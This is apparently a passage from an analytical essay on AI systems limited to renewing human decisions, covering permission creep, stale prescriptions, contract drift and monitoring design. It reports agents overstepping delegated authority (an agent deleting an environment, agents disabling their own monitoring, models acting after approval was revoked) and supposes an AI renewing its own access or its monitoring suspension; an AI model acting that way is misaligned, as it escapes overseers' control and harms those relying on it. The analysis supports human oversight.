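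Software permissions cause trouble mainly because programs record them too broadly. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to answer a customer's question and lets it search a folder for prices. Tired of repeated prompts, the user clicks "Always Allow." Later the agent uses the same search tool on the user's entire home directory, finds sensitive files and emails them out. The program allows the second search because it stored a permission for the tool, regardless of what the tool searches. On the renewal test, both the object and the purpose of the search have changed.

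Sometimes the purpose of a permission ends while everything else stays the same. *Lingering Authority* (2026) describes a coding agent that needs a second file for one step of its task, and argues that access to the file should end with that step. A task can also move on to a more serious step. Zhang and Zhang point out that an agent needs different authority when it goes from testing code to publishing it, even if the agent itself hasn't changed.

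The remaining hard case is a decision that has already lapsed. Suppose a patient who stopped renewing a prescription six months ago asks for the same drug at the same dose for the same reason. The AI has no current decision to continue. The lapse may have been an oversight, or the physician may have wanted the treatment to end, and the record usually doesn't show which. Restarting can also differ medically from continuing. After a gap of several days, for example, physicians restart the epilepsy drug lamotrigine at a low dose, because restarting at the full dose can cause a dangerous rash.

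This rule would be harsh if the AI's system was offline on the last day of the term, so the person who makes the original decision can add a short grace period, say seven days, in which the AI may still renew.

Price formulas, lists of substitutes and grace periods all require a person to decide more in advance. This approach also has a limit. If a contract let the AI accept any price up to double the original, the result would be labeled a renewal, but the AI would still be making a real decision about how much to pay.

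### When the same words make a new decision

An engineer finds a crack in a bridge and closes it for 30 days. A crew repairs the crack in three weeks. On day 30 an AI renews the closure in the same words, and the order now keeps drivers off a safe bridge. Nobody decided to close a safe bridge, which is the argument for calling the renewal a new decision.

European courts have had to settle a version of this question, because people have a limited time to challenge an official decision and could otherwise get a new deadline by asking again. According to a case summary on BAILII, a legal database, a decision merely confirms an earlier one if it contains no new factors and was not preceded by a re-examination. The courts look at the substance of an act rather than its form. The General Court (2019) applied this reasoning to an email that referred a person back to an earlier refusal of access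 to their data.

The same application can also lead to a new decision in a new year. Another BAILII summary concerns requests for European fisheries aid that officials carried forward because the first year's money had run out. The court treated the next review of such a request as a re-assessment in the context of the new financial year.

Under the European test, an AI that repeats the old decision without looking at the case again only confirms it, while one that re-examines the case and reaches the same answer has made a new decision. This is awkward because the more carefully an AI checks whether a drug still suits a patient, the less its act resembles a renewal. As with ministerial acts, a person can avoid this problem by fixing in advance which facts the AI must check and what follows from each. If the engineer had written "renew only while the crack is unrepaired," the AI could have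 looked up the repair and escalated without judging whether the bridge was safe.

Defenders of a simple rule can reply that it can't take every change into account. Something always changes between one cycle and the next, if only because the patient is 90 days older, so an AI that treated every change as a new decision could never renew anything. If only important changes counted, the AI would have to judge which ones are important, and the limit exists to leave that kind of judgment to people.

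In Zhang and Zhang's scheme, a user who grants a permission also lists the kinds of change that leave it in force, so the user does not have to approve every update to the agent. Any other change that the monitoring software observes suspends the permission, even if the next action would be harmless.

A list of permitted changes works better for software than for patients. A monitor can record most changes to a program and flag any that are not on the list, including ones nobody foresaw. No one could list every harmless change in a patient's life, and the AI would not observe most of them. A medical rule therefore has to list the premises that must still hold, and even Santos-Grueiro's stricter scheme gives no guarantee about facts the policy leaves out.

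An AI can delay the choice between renewing and refusing. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* distinguishes escalating a request from holding it until a required condition is resolved. For example, an AI could hold a prescription renewal while waiting for a blood test result, provided the result arrives before the prescription runs out.

The reply is right that people can hold an AI to a list of checks, but not to noticing everything that might matter. If the engineer's order never mentioned the repair, an AI that renews the closure has stayed within its authority. It has renewed a *stale decision*, one still in force although at least one of its premises has become false. The fault then lies in the list of premises, so tightening the limits on the AI would not correct it.

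### Permissions that spread beyond their purpose

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, November 2026), a Carnegie Mellon University study, gives some idea of how permissions spread in practice. The researchers started with 3,754 records from two public collections, the AIAAIC repository and the AI Incident Database. Searches by product, tag and title produced 979 candidates. They then removed 29 duplicates and 255 records that did not involve a real agent, an actual failure or an interaction with people, leaving 695 incidents.

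The researchers developed 12 categories of failure from the incidents, revising them over more than sixteen rounds. An incident could fall into several categories. They also coded the agent's autonomy as low if a person took part in each step and high if the agent acted on its own between points of human involvement. Two researchers coded 139 of the incidents separately and agreed closely. The searches missed some incidents: in a sample of 280 records they had passed over, 23 belonged in the study, which suggests that about 230 were missing overall. All 23 fit the existing categories.

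The category closest to this subject is "overextension of delegated authority," in which a permission or decision a user delegated for one purpose gradually extends to others. It covers 44 of the 695 incidents, or about 6%. Sixteen occurred at low autonomy and 28 at high autonomy.

Each of the study's main examples fails the renewal test:

- Microsoft Copilot kept returning stored content from more than 20,000 GitHub repositories after their owners had made them private or deleted them. The original decision to make the code public was no longer live.
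- Users had let Apple's Siri listen for the words "Hey Siri." A lawsuit alleged that Siri also recorded other conversations and that the data reached advertisers, which would be a different purpose. Apple paid $95 million to settle and did not admit liability.
- In December 2025 Amazon's coding agent Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access while fixing a bug. This let it skip the sign-off by two people that such changes normally need. Kiro deleted and recreated the environment it was working on, and a cloud service in mainland China went down for about 13 hours. Amazon had granted the access to the engineer for the engineer's own role, so the object had changed.

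Overextension makes up 3.5% of the low-autonomy incidents and 11.6% of the high-autonomy ones. Wang and colleagues do not infer from such differences that independent agents overextend their authority more often. Their counts cover only incidents that journalists and databases recorded, and most of the high-autonomy incidents are recent, so the comparison is partly between older and newer systems. None of the three examples involved an AI restricted to renewals. They show how permissions spread where no such restriction exists, but provide little evidence of how well one would work.

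Agents can also widen a permission by misreading it. In October 2026, OpenAI reported on agents that took routine instructions as wider permission (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026).

Santos-Grueiro's evidence comes from 17 security advisories for three agent products. In 12 of them, the approval had never covered what the agent did. In the other five, the approval remained in effect after the facts it depended on had changed, for example when somebody rewrote a script after a user had approved it. These five resemble the bridge closure, because the approval still looked valid.

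Santos-Grueiro also tested whether five AI models would respect a change in their authority when the instructions stated the rule. Without an alert, all five usually completed the task anyway, even when they could have looked up the change. A timely alert prevented nearly all of these unauthorized actions by GPT, Fable and Sonnet, but fewer by Qwen and Gemma. In separate coding tasks, GPT, Fable and Sonnet tried to publish 12 changes after the approval was revoked. A service that checked only the code accepted all 12, and one that also checked the approval accepted none. These results support building the limit into the software that carries out renewals instead of instructing the AI to respect it.

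### Reusing approvals only while their conditions hold

Asking a person before every action would prevent many of these failures, but people tire of being asked. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes how frequent requests lead users to grant broad, lasting permissions just to stop the prompts, while infrequent ones leave outdated permissions in force. It also notes that an expiry date helps only partly, because a credential may still be valid after the agent has finished the task.

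Zhou and Zhang propose reusing an approval for as long as its conditions remain valid. Several actions may carry out a single decision by the user, and the agent need not ask again before taking a new action within that decision's scope. The user would step in when the agent requests more access or when it is unclear whether the approval applies. This is close to continuation-only authority, but it covers software actions rather than prescriptions or contracts.

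Li and colleagues have built a system of this kind, ConLeash, which sits between an agent and its tools. It describes each action by where the data come from, where they go, how sensitive they are and what the action does to them. ConLeash lets an action go ahead if it falls within a boundary the user has approved. Otherwise, it prompts the user and turns the answer into a rule for later actions. In the earlier example, the user could allow searches of the sales folder, and ConLeash would prompt them again before a search of the home directory. Users can also set prohibitions that no later approval overrides.

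On a benchmark of 984 recorded sequences of actions, ConLeash let through 98.3% of harmless actions without asking and caught 99.4% of those that went beyond the approval. In 50 real sessions, it caught 278 of 291 boundary crossings (95.5%). In a study with 16 participants, 15 preferred it to the usual choice between allowing a tool once and allowing it always, and one had no preference.

These are good results for a single check, but small error rates add up over repeated use. If ConLeash misses 4.5% of crossings and each miss is independent, the chance that it misses at least one of 20 crossings is 1 − 0.955²⁰, or about 60%. Assuming independence is a simplification, because an agent that repeats the same kind of crossing may get caught every time or never.

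ConLeash also allows more than the renewal test would. A user who approves searches of the sales folder has not considered each search the agent will run there, so the approval works as a general limit. That limit can also widen, because a user who lets the agent cross it usually creates a broader permission for next time. For a prescription or a contract, the useful part is comparing each new act with a recorded approval and asking a person when the two don't match.

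### What the AI can still influence

Even perfect enforcement of the test leaves the AI some power, because the test applies to one decision at a time. Suppose a foundation's board approved 20 one-year grants, and an AI handles the renewals. Every renewal may satisfy all five conditions, but the AI still chooses which grants continue. With a yes-or-no choice for each grant, there are 2²⁰ (1,048,576) possible outcomes, and the board approved only the one in which all 20 groups are funded.

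If the AI can also escalate, each grant has three options and the number of possible outcomes rises to 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion. Repeated renewals also increase the number, even without escalation. A lapsed grant cannot return without the board, so over four yearly renewals each grant either ends at one of the four or survives them all. With five possible histories per grant, the whole set has 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion.

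These figures measure how much freedom the AI has, and most of the outcomes would be harmless. None includes a grant the board never approved. Fixed rules quickly reduce the number of possible outcomes. If rules settle 17 of the 20 renewals, the AI decides only the other three, which leaves eight outcomes.

The combination of choices can still matter. An AI that renews the grants in the north of a city and lets those in the south lapse has given the foundation a new policy. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) describes the general risk that individually permitted actions may transform a business process in ways no one authorized. Individual choices can also look trivial but have serious consequences. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a source that may answer only "yes" or "no" when asked whether a draft is approved for release.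 The answer contains almost no information, but it determines whether confidential data leave the organization.

An auditor who compared each renewed grant with its original record would miss a bias toward the north, because every record would match. The auditor would have to compare how often grants lapse in each area, and small numbers make that difficult. Suppose each half of the city has ten grants. If the AI picked five grants at random to lapse, all five would be in the south only 1.6% of the time, so that result would deserve an explanation. If it picked just two, both would be in the south about 24% of the time, and the auditor could conclude very little.

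Showing people the combined effect before they approve an action may help. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) tested a display that explains what a pending action and the agent's earlier actions would do together. Reviewers using it understood the situation better, decided faster and approved fewer unsafe actions than reviewers who had the same evidence in an ordinary log. However, the sample was too small to be confident about the difference in approvals. The foundation could similarly show its board all the grants that would remain after the AI's proposed renewals.

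It could also bar the AI from letting grants lapse and require it to send the board every grant it does not renew. The AI would still choose which grants the board reconsiders, and the board might never review a weak grant that the AI kept renewing.

### If the AI's aims differ from its users'

An AI can acquire unwanted aims in ordinary ways. For example, a developer who rewards it for closing cases quickly may end up with an AI that avoids escalating them. The question is how much damage such an AI could do if it were limited to renewing decisions humans have already made.

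If software enforces the limit, such an AI cannot start a payment, prescribe a new drug or give itself access that nobody approved. Zhang and Zhang prove a similar result for their model. However an agent changes, its effects stay within a ceiling the user set, as long as a monitor outside the agent's control checks every action and correctly identifies what it could do. This guarantee is valuable because it does not depend on the agent having good aims. Zhang and Zhang acknowledge that their proof does not establish that the agent's actions serve the user's intent. Tallam likewise describes an architecture that governs what an agent does and leaves the underlying model's behavior to other methods.

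An AI that stays within the limit could still deliberately keep a harmful decision in force, end a useful one or withhold an awkward case from human reviewers. It could also get around the test if it supplies the facts the test relies on. In Santos-Grueiro's design, the agent can pass along a reference to an approval, but the evidence behind the approval comes from the services responsible for each fact, and the agent cannot create or alter it. This separation is harder to arrange when the AI gathers the evidence by talking to people, as in Utah's pilot.

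The limit is weakest when the AI may renew decisions about its own position. If an organization grants an AI access to its systems for a year and lets the AI renew that access, the AI never has to ask again. It could also keep renewing a temporary suspension of its own monitoring. Both renewals could meet all five conditions, because a person made the original decision and nothing about it has changed. In Zhang and Zhang's model, only a new grant from the user can replace the ceiling, and no evidence the agent produces can raise it. Continuation-only authority needs a similar exception, so that only a person may renew a decision about the AI's own access, oversight or replacement.

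## How renewed decisions outlive the facts behind them

A physician prescribes a strong painkiller for a patient's injured knee. The painkiller can cause stomach ulcers, so the physician adds omeprazole, which reduces stomach acid. Four months later the knee has healed and the patient has stopped the painkiller, so the original reason for the omeprazole no longer applies. An AI renews the omeprazole anyway. The drug, dose, patient and directions match the original prescription, and the label does not include the reason the drug was prescribed.

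This decision became stale because a fact outside the record changed, not because anyone altered it or copied it wrongly. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* distinguishes whether evidence is valid from whether it still applies. Its example is a trading agent that a firm has tested under certain market conditions. If markets crash, the test results are still accurate, but they no longer justify letting the agent trade alone. Similarly, an accurate record of why the patient needed omeprazole in March does not show that they need it in July.

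### What the AI can check and what it cannot

Suppose the physician wrote "only while taking the painkiller" on the omeprazole prescription, and the AI asks about the painkiller before every renewal. The AI is then checking the premise behind the prescription, and it will notice if the patient has stopped taking the painkiller, unless the patient gives a wrong answer.

The AI may also fail to check a premise that it could check. The pharmacy's records might show that the patient last collected the painkiller months ago, but a system that searches them only for a newer omeprazole prescription would miss this. Better software or a longer checklist can fix the problem.

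Many premises are never recorded. The physician may have expected to stop the omeprazole after six weeks and told only the patient. Physicians also rely on facts they would never think to list, such as that no better treatment exists. Recording a premise does not help if the AI has no data on it, as with the laboratory results that Utah's system may not receive.

Asking the patient fills only part of this gap. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy notes that patients may not volunteer a new diagnosis of bipolar disorder, which matters for anyone taking an SSRI, a common type of antidepressant. A question about "recent changes in health" works only if the patient realizes the change is relevant.

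### How stale decisions build up

A simple model shows how much depends on the checks. It is an illustration, with assumed rates. Start with a large group of valid decisions. In every cycle, two things happen:

1. Each valid decision goes stale with probability *q*.
2. A check then removes each stale decision with probability *s*, either by letting it lapse or by escalating it to a person who ends it. The check never removes a valid decision.

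If V is the number of valid decisions and S the number of stale ones, then after one more cycle:

V′ = (1 − q)V

S′ = (1 − s)(S + qV)

Dividing the second line by the first gives the new ratio of stale to valid decisions, r′ = (1 − s)(r + q) / (1 − q). The ratio stops changing when r′ equals r, which happens at

r = (1 − s)q / (s − q), as long as s is greater than q.

The stale share of all decisions in force is r / (1 + r). The table shows this share when 2% of valid decisions go stale in each cycle, which is about 8% a year if cycles last 90 days.

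| Chance that the check removes a stale decision | After 4 cycles (1 year) | After 12 cycles (3 years) | After 40 cycles (10 years) | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.9% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 6.1% | 12.6% | 17.9% | 18.4% |
| 2% | 7.4% | 19.4% | 44.4% | towards 100% |
| 0% | 7.8% | 21.5% | 55.4% | towards 100% |

In every cycle, the valid group shrinks by a fraction q, while checks remove a fraction s of the stale group. If s is no greater than q, stale decisions eventually make up nearly everything still in force. For premises that the checks can't test, s is zero and the stale share after k cycles is 1 − (1 − q)^k.

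A short pilot can miss the benefit of checking for stale decisions. After one year (the first column), 6.1% of decisions are stale with a check that catches one stale decision in ten, compared with 7.8% with no check. An evaluator would need a large sample to detect that difference. After ten years, 17.9% are stale with the check and 55.4% without it.

### What the model leaves out

The model follows one group of decisions and adds no new ones. If a person replaces every decision the check removes with a fresh one, the long-run ratio of stale to valid decisions is (1 − s)q / s instead. A 10% check then leaves about 15% of decisions stale, and a 1% check leaves about 66% stale rather than 100%.

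It also assumes that a false premise stays false. *ERRAND* (2026), which studies how AI agents should maintain their stored knowledge, uses a similar model in which facts can switch back. For example, a patient's heartburn may return and make an outdated prescription right again. If premises became true again as often as they became false, and nobody checked them, the stale share would settle at 50%.

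A more serious simplification is the assumption that every stale decision has the same chance of removal in every cycle. A real check tends to miss the same things each time. Suppose it always catches half of all changes, such as new drugs in the dispensing record, and never catches the other half, such as failing kidneys. Its catch rate for new problems is still 50%, as in the table's first row, but after 12 cycles about 12% of decisions are stale, not 2%, and the share keeps rising.

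The model also treats decisions as independent. Among 1,000 valid prescriptions, about 20 would go stale per cycle, usually between 11 and 29. Suppose instead that all 1,000 are for the same drug and depend on the premise that it is safe. If new research has a 2% chance of overturning that premise in each cycle, the average is still 20 per cycle, but in most cycles none go stale, and when the premise is overturned, all 1,000 do at once. An error rate measured over cycles when nothing changed would not reveal this risk. But a single safety warning could lead the company to stop all 1,000 renewals, provided someone connects the warning to the AI's drug list.

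Facts about a patient can change together, which can help an AI notice a change it cannot see directly. A hospital stay may change the patient's diagnosis, kidney function and medicines at once. An AI that cannot see the kidney test may still see the new medicines, and it could treat them as a reason to escalate.

Finally, no real check removes only stale decisions. A stricter check catches more of them but also interrupts more treatments that patients still need.

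### What happens to prescriptions that keep repeating

British repeat prescriptions come closest to a long-running test of these ideas. A general practitioner (GP) authorizes a repeat, and the practice reissues it on request until a review is due. In *The scale of repeat prescribing*, Petty, Zermansky and Alldred (2014) found that repeats made up 77% of about 4.5 million prescription items in one large English urban area in a year.

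Omeprazole is a proton pump inhibitor, a type of drug that medical practices often keep prescribing for years. Plehhova, Wray and colleagues (2025), in *Prescribing practices for proton pump inhibitors among primary care physicians in England*, searched the records of 675,951 adults at 62 practices and found 77,356 who took one of these drugs continuously.

| Reason recorded for the drug | Share of the 77,356 patients |
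|---|---|
| None linked to the prescription | 62% |
| A condition that calls for at most three months of treatment | 34% |
| A condition that justifies long-term treatment | 4% |

Of the patients with a short-term condition, 86% had started the drug more than five years earlier, which is over 20 renewals at 90 days per cycle. Across all 77,356 patients, 38% had no medication review on record for the past year.

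These figures probably overstate how many prescriptions were no longer needed. About 68% of the patients had prescriptions for other medicines that can upset the stomach, so many of them may have had a good but unrecorded reason to take the drug. Practices may also have reviewed the drug without entering the right code. Several of the researchers work for Reckitt, which sells Gaviscon, a heartburn remedy that competes with these drugs. Poor records are a less convincing explanation for the patients with a short-term condition, although some of them may have had symptoms whenever they tried to stop taking the drug.

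Antidepressants show how outdated prescriptions accumulate. *Structured Online Support to Inform and Assist Antidepressant Deprescribing in Primary Care*, a trial protocol, cites data in which 46% of people who start an antidepressant continue for longer than recommended, but such people make up 61% of current users. The second figure is higher because people who stop on time leave the pool of current users, while those who continue stay in it for years. *Predicting intentions towards long-term antidepressant use* reports that a third to a half of long-term users may have no evidence-based reason to continue.

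Some prescriptions start in temporary circumstances and continue after those circumstances end. *Incidence and duration of hospital-initiated opioids, benzodiazepines and antipsychotics* followed patients who first received these drugs in the hospital. About 21% of those given benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, used them for more than six months. The researchers reviewed the reasons for treatment and judged 83% of the benzodiazepine prescribing inappropriate.

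In other cases nobody decided that the treatment should be long-term. *Deprescribing* describes the "sneak repeat", in which a patient asks for more tablets and the GP reissues the prescription without formally reconsidering it. An AI that took over such a prescription could cite an original decision, but that decision covered only the first supply.

Regular reviews should limit the build-up, but many patients go without them. Joseph, Knaggs and colleagues (2023), in *Frequency and impact of medication reviews*, examined the records of 591,726 people in the UK aged 65 or over who took at least one medicine. Only 51.6% had a review on record in 2019.

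People who missed one review also tended to miss the next. The study's counts imply that 63% of those with a review in 2018 had another in 2019, compared with 37% of those without one in 2018. As a result, 28% had no review in either year, compared with the 22% expected if the two years were unrelated. Repeating the reviews therefore has the same weakness as repeating a check that misses the same things each time, because it misses many of the same patients.

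### What a review changes

Since 2020, England has paid for *structured medication reviews*, in which a professional, usually a pharmacist, goes through all of a patient's medicines. Sheppard, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of structured medication reviews on prescribing in English primary care*, studied 635,698 eligible patients at 783 practices. Between April 2020 and September 2022, which included much of the COVID-19 pandemic, 12.9% of them had at least one review.

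Most of the reviewed patients had no change in treatment afterward, and even known hazards often remained. Of 324 patients taking drug combinations that can cause stomach or intestinal bleeding, 38% were no longer taking them three months after the review. Among patients with a prescribing error that can worsen asthma, 12.5% no longer had the error.

Sheppard and colleagues also matched 71,939 reviewed patients with unreviewed patients of the same sex, age group and practice. The reviewed patients were more likely both to stop existing medicines and to start new ones. Their odds of starting a statin, which lowers cholesterol, were 78% higher. The study was observational, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Still, it suggests a limit of renewal checks, since an AI that looks at one existing prescription at a time isn't checking for medicines the patient is missing.

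A prescription often continues even after someone identifies it as outdated. In an Italian trial, *Expert-based medication reviews to reduce polypharmacy in older patients in primary care*, experts rated 419 drugs inappropriate, and GPs stopped 102 of them (24%). For 131 of the drugs they kept, the GPs said the patient had a reason to take the drug. Some of these GPs may have been defending a habit, but others probably knew a fact that the experts did not.

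Reviews aimed specifically at stopping drugs can do better. *Deprescribing in older patients with hyperpolypharmacy* tested such reviews in patients who took many medicines. After six months, patients in the review group had stopped or reduced 29% of their acid-reducing drugs, compared with 4% under usual care. Across all drugs, they had stopped or reduced an average of 2.5 per patient, compared with 1.7 under usual care. Neither the total number of medicines in use nor quality of life changed.

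These studies allow a rough estimate of *s* for human care. If half of patients have a review each year, and a review ends a quarter of outdated prescriptions, then reviews remove about one in eight outdated prescriptions per year, or roughly 3% per 90-day cycle. With *q* at 2%, the stale share after 12 cycles would be about 18%, not far below the 21.5% with no checks. The estimate combines data from different countries and definitions, and is probably too pessimistic because physicians also stop drugs outside formal reviews. In the trial just described, patients under usual care stopped or reduced an average of 1.7 drugs each.

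A high share of outdated prescriptions also doesn't necessarily mean serious harm. *Appropriateness over Numbers* cites a synthesis of 259 studies of more than 300,000 older adults, in which reducing the number of medicines did not significantly change mortality. Many outdated prescriptions may do little damage, and stopping a medicine carries risks too. But an average over all drugs is a poor measure of the harm from the dangerous ones. An unnecessary blood thinner is a much more urgent problem than unnecessary omeprazole.

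### Whether AI agents notice outdated facts

Unlike a busy GP, an AI has time to check every premise each time a decision is renewed. But experiments from 2026 suggest that language-model agents usually find a change when someone asks about it, and often do not look for one unprompted.

*BlindToChange* (Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi, 2026) tested eight models on people who had recently died or left office. One direct question asked whether Tony Hoare, a computer scientist who died in March 2026, was alive. One indirect question asked which veteran British computer scientists could write a foreword for a book. The researchers kept only the indirect questions for which the model, without web access, named the outdated person in all three tries. They then gave the model web search and counted how often it still recommended that person.

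At high reasoning effort, nearly all the systems answered at least 96.5% of the direct questions about deaths correctly. With the search tools the models' developers provide, accuracy was a median of 27.5 percentage points lower on the indirect questions. The gap was 15 points for people who had left office. Phukan and colleagues suggest that models check officeholders more readily because officeholders change routinely. This pattern is worrying for renewals, where a rare change, such as a new ulcer, can matter most.

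The models failed mainly because they did not check. In 13 of 15 test setups, at least 75% of the failures on deaths came from models that ran no search that could have revealed the death. More reasoning effort often helped. In one setup, it raised GPT-5.4's score on the indirect questions from 35.5% to 94.5%. But Phukan and colleagues point out that an agent "can only check the assumptions it thinks of," and a renewal has the same limit when the decision's premises are not written down.

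The wording of a request matters as well. Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, wrote 400 scenarios in which a later remark makes an earlier one outdated without contradicting it. In one, a user who cycles to work later mentions a broken leg. The best existing model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had these scores:

| How the question treats the old fact | The new remark concerns the same fact | The new remark affects it indirectly |
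|---|---|---|
| Asks whether it still holds | 92% | 69% |
| Takes it for granted | 30% | 14% |
| Does not mention it, though the answer depends on it | 71% | 55% |

A request to renew a prescription presupposes that the patient still needs the drug, so it belongs in the row with the lowest scores. The omeprazole case also belongs in the right-hand column, because the news is about the knee, not the stomach. An AI could avoid much of this problem by turning each renewal request into direct questions about its premises.

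An agent that cannot check everything may check the wrong things. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (Nakayashiki, 2026) gave agents six short notes and let them open the source records behind only two. According to one note, a targeted discount had driven customers away and nobody should repeat it. In half the cases, a later record had withdrawn this prohibition.

The agents opened the record behind the prohibition in only about 20% of cases. When the prohibition was out of date, 77% of decisions still followed it. Nakayashiki then made the agents use one of their two checks on that record, and the number of decisions that matched the current record rose from 34 to 145 out of 150. The agents could therefore use the correction once they saw it.

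Two follow-up experiments are useful for designing renewal checks. Showing the agents the date of the latest record behind each note did not clearly change what they checked. Telling them to prefer notes that limit one of their options clearly changed what they checked and raised the share of correct decisions by 89 percentage points in the setting where Nakayashiki tried it. The setting was artificial, and the agents chose more sensibly when they could open four records instead of two. A renewal system usually has few premises to check, so it could check them all.

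Finding the current fact is not always enough, because a search may also return outdated versions. In *StaleBench*, Murshed (2026) tested how software retrieves facts that have changed, such as which team a cyclist rides for. Ordinary similarity search returned an outdated version first for 53% of questions. Sorting the top results by date put the current version first in 92.5% of cases, but the outdated one usually stayed in the results.

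That leftover version can mislead a model. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) gave two small models four statements, including the latest version of a fact, and told them that later statements replace earlier ones. Both models answered all 74 questions correctly. When the researchers swapped one unrelated statement for the outdated version, accuracy fell to 44.6% for one model and 87.8% for the other. The updates were invented and often contradicted common knowledge, which may have made the models more likely to answer with the old versions. Larger models may do better. A renewal system can reduce the risk by marking old test results and medicine lists as out of date before the AI reads them.

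None of this helps when no record of the change exists. *When Nothing Announces the Change* (2026) describes an agent that stores a contact's phone number, which somebody then reassigns without notice. The agent's note accurately records what it saw, and only checking the live database again would reveal that the note is out of date. For a patient, the equivalent check may be a blood test or an examination, which an AI working through a website cannot perform.

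These experiments did not involve prescription renewals, and some of the models are no longer the newest. Their most useful result is that agents did well on premises they were asked about but were least reliable on premises nobody had listed. Listing premises in advance should therefore make renewals much safer.

### The objection that human renewers also know little

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy defended its pilot partly by arguing that many ordinary renewals also rely on little information, and several studies support this. Leite-Costa, Rodrigues and colleagues (2023), in *Time optimization in primary care*, timed 100 renewals by Portuguese GPs and found that they took 1 minute 55 seconds on average. In the United States, *Implementation of an Integrated, Clinical Decision Support Tool* reports that typical renewal screens show clinicians little information and that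 the volume of requests makes a full look at the record unlikely. *Repeat prescribing of medications* found that 5 of 48 London practices let non-clinical staff override an overdue review and print the prescription.

This comparison is persuasive for single renewals, because an AI that asks about side effects, new medicines and recent illness every 90 days probably learns more than a GP who approves a request in two minutes. The comparison is weaker for long chains of renewals, for three reasons.

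A quick human renewal is rarely the patient's only contact with the clinic. In the study by Sheppard and colleagues, older patients who had no structured review still had a median of three contacts with primary care staff in three months. Each contact was another chance for someone to notice a change. If AI renewals make some of these visits unnecessary, they remove checks that were never a formal part of the renewal process. The form of contact may matter too. In *Outcomes of Structured Medication Reviews for Selected Patients*, Wilcock, Motta and Burgin (2025) collected 2,858 review reports in Cornwall and found that patients preferred remote reviews, but changes to medicines were more common after meetings in person.

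Different clinicians miss different things, so a patient whose usual GP overlooks a problem may see a colleague who spots it next time. A single AI system asks every patient the same questions at every renewal, so a gap in the questions affects all patients and is repeated each time.

Matching existing practice is a low standard. If many English patients spend more than five years on a drug meant to be taken for three months, an AI that renews prescriptions only as well as people do would continue the problem at lower cost.

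The objection still leaves room for AI to improve on human care. Suppose an AI catches only one stale prescription in ten at each 90-day renewal. Over four renewals a year, it has about a 34% chance (1 − 0.9⁴) of catching a given stale prescription, compared with the rough estimate of one in eight for human reviews. But the AI has this advantage only on premises it can see or ask about.

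## How small changes add up over repeated renewals

A hospital pays $100,000 a year for cleaning and lets an AI renew the contract as long as the new price is within 2% of last year's. The supplier asks for 2% more every year, and the AI accepts each time. After 20 renewals, the hospital pays about $148,600 a year. Every renewal followed the rule, but nobody at the hospital agreed to a 49% increase.

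*Drift* is the difference between the original decision and its current version that builds up through small changes over several renewal cycles. This differs from staleness, where a decision goes wrong because the facts change while its text stays the same.

A strict renewal changes only how long a decision lasts, so its conditions stay the same however many times it is renewed. Drift begins when an organization allows small adjustments to the conditions, when an AI rewords the reasons for a decision as it passes them on, or when the AI uses its own earlier renewals as a guide to later ones.

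### Which version to compare with

The hospital's mistake was to compare each price with the previous one. That rule allows a price of up to P₀ × 1.02ⁿ after n renewals, where P₀ is the original price, so the price can rise without limit as renewals continue. If the hospital had compared each price with the original, the AI could not have accepted more than P₀ × 1.02, or $102,000, however many times it renewed.

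Small cuts can add up in the same way. If the supplier cuts the cleaning hours by 2% at each annual renewal and the AI compares them only with the previous year's, the hospital will have lost a third of its cleaning hours after 20 renewals.

Comparing each renewal with the original decision sends more cases to people. Suppose the supplier's price rises by 0.5% each cycle. The AI can accept three increases, but the fourth takes the total just past the 2% limit, so the case goes to a person. If that person accepts the new price, their decision becomes the original for later renewals. This is extra work, but it means somebody at the hospital has agreed to the higher price.

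Whether an AI compares each renewal with the previous one or with the original matters for more than prices. Suppose a hospital lets an AI replace a discontinued glove with any model that matches the last one on nine of ten features. After ten replacements, the gloves may share no feature with the ones the hospital chose. If every replacement has to match the original glove on nine features, it can never differ from the original on more than one.

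Utah's pilot could have this problem. From the second AI renewal onward, both the label the patient photographs and the newest pharmacy record may come from the AI's own last order, so matching them would only compare the prescription with its previous version. To compare it with the original, the system has to keep the physician's order and read it at each renewal.

### Random errors and one-sided errors

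How fast a chain of renewals drifts depends on whether its errors cancel out. Suppose each renewal adds an error that is equally likely to be positive or negative, with a typical size of σ. The total error after n cycles is D = e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ. Squaring D gives the square of each error plus products of different errors, such as e₁e₂. If the errors are independent, those products are positive as often as negative and average to zero. The average of D² is therefore nσ², and the typical size of D is σ√n, so four times as many cycles only doubles the drift.

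Errors in the same direction don't cancel, so their total grows in proportion to the number of renewals. Twenty increases of 2% add up to 40%, or 49% with compounding.

| Renewals | Every step is 2% up from the last version | Each step is 2% up or down at random (typical gap) | Each version is within 2% of the original (largest gap) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8% | 4% | 2% |
| 20 | 49% | 9% | 2% |
| 40 | 121% | 13% | 2% |

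Typing mistakes may raise or lower a price, but suppliers rarely ask for less money. Where someone gains from a change, the errors are likely to be in that person's favor.

Most real chains of renewals probably contain both random errors and a steady push. If each renewal has a random error of about 2% and a steady upward push of 0.5%, the push accounts for 2% after four cycles and the random errors for about 4%. The two are equal after 16 cycles. After 64, the push accounts for 32% and the random errors for 16%. In general, a steady push of size b overtakes random errors of size σ after (σ/b)² cycles. With 90-day cycles, 16 cycles take about four years, so people running a one-year pilot could easily mistake the start of a steady trend for noise.

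### When an AI rewrites the terms

An AI can also change terms by accident, for example if it produces a new copy of the whole record at each renewal. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, measured how much damage repeated editing does. They collected real documents from 52 fields, including accounting ledgers, recipes and music notation, and wrote pairs of instructions that should cancel out, so that a perfect model would return the original document. In one pair, the model is asked to split a ledger into separate files by expense type and then to merge them back in date order.

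Nineteen models each completed ten such round trips, or 20 edits, on documents of a few thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). After each round trip, a program compared the result with the original.

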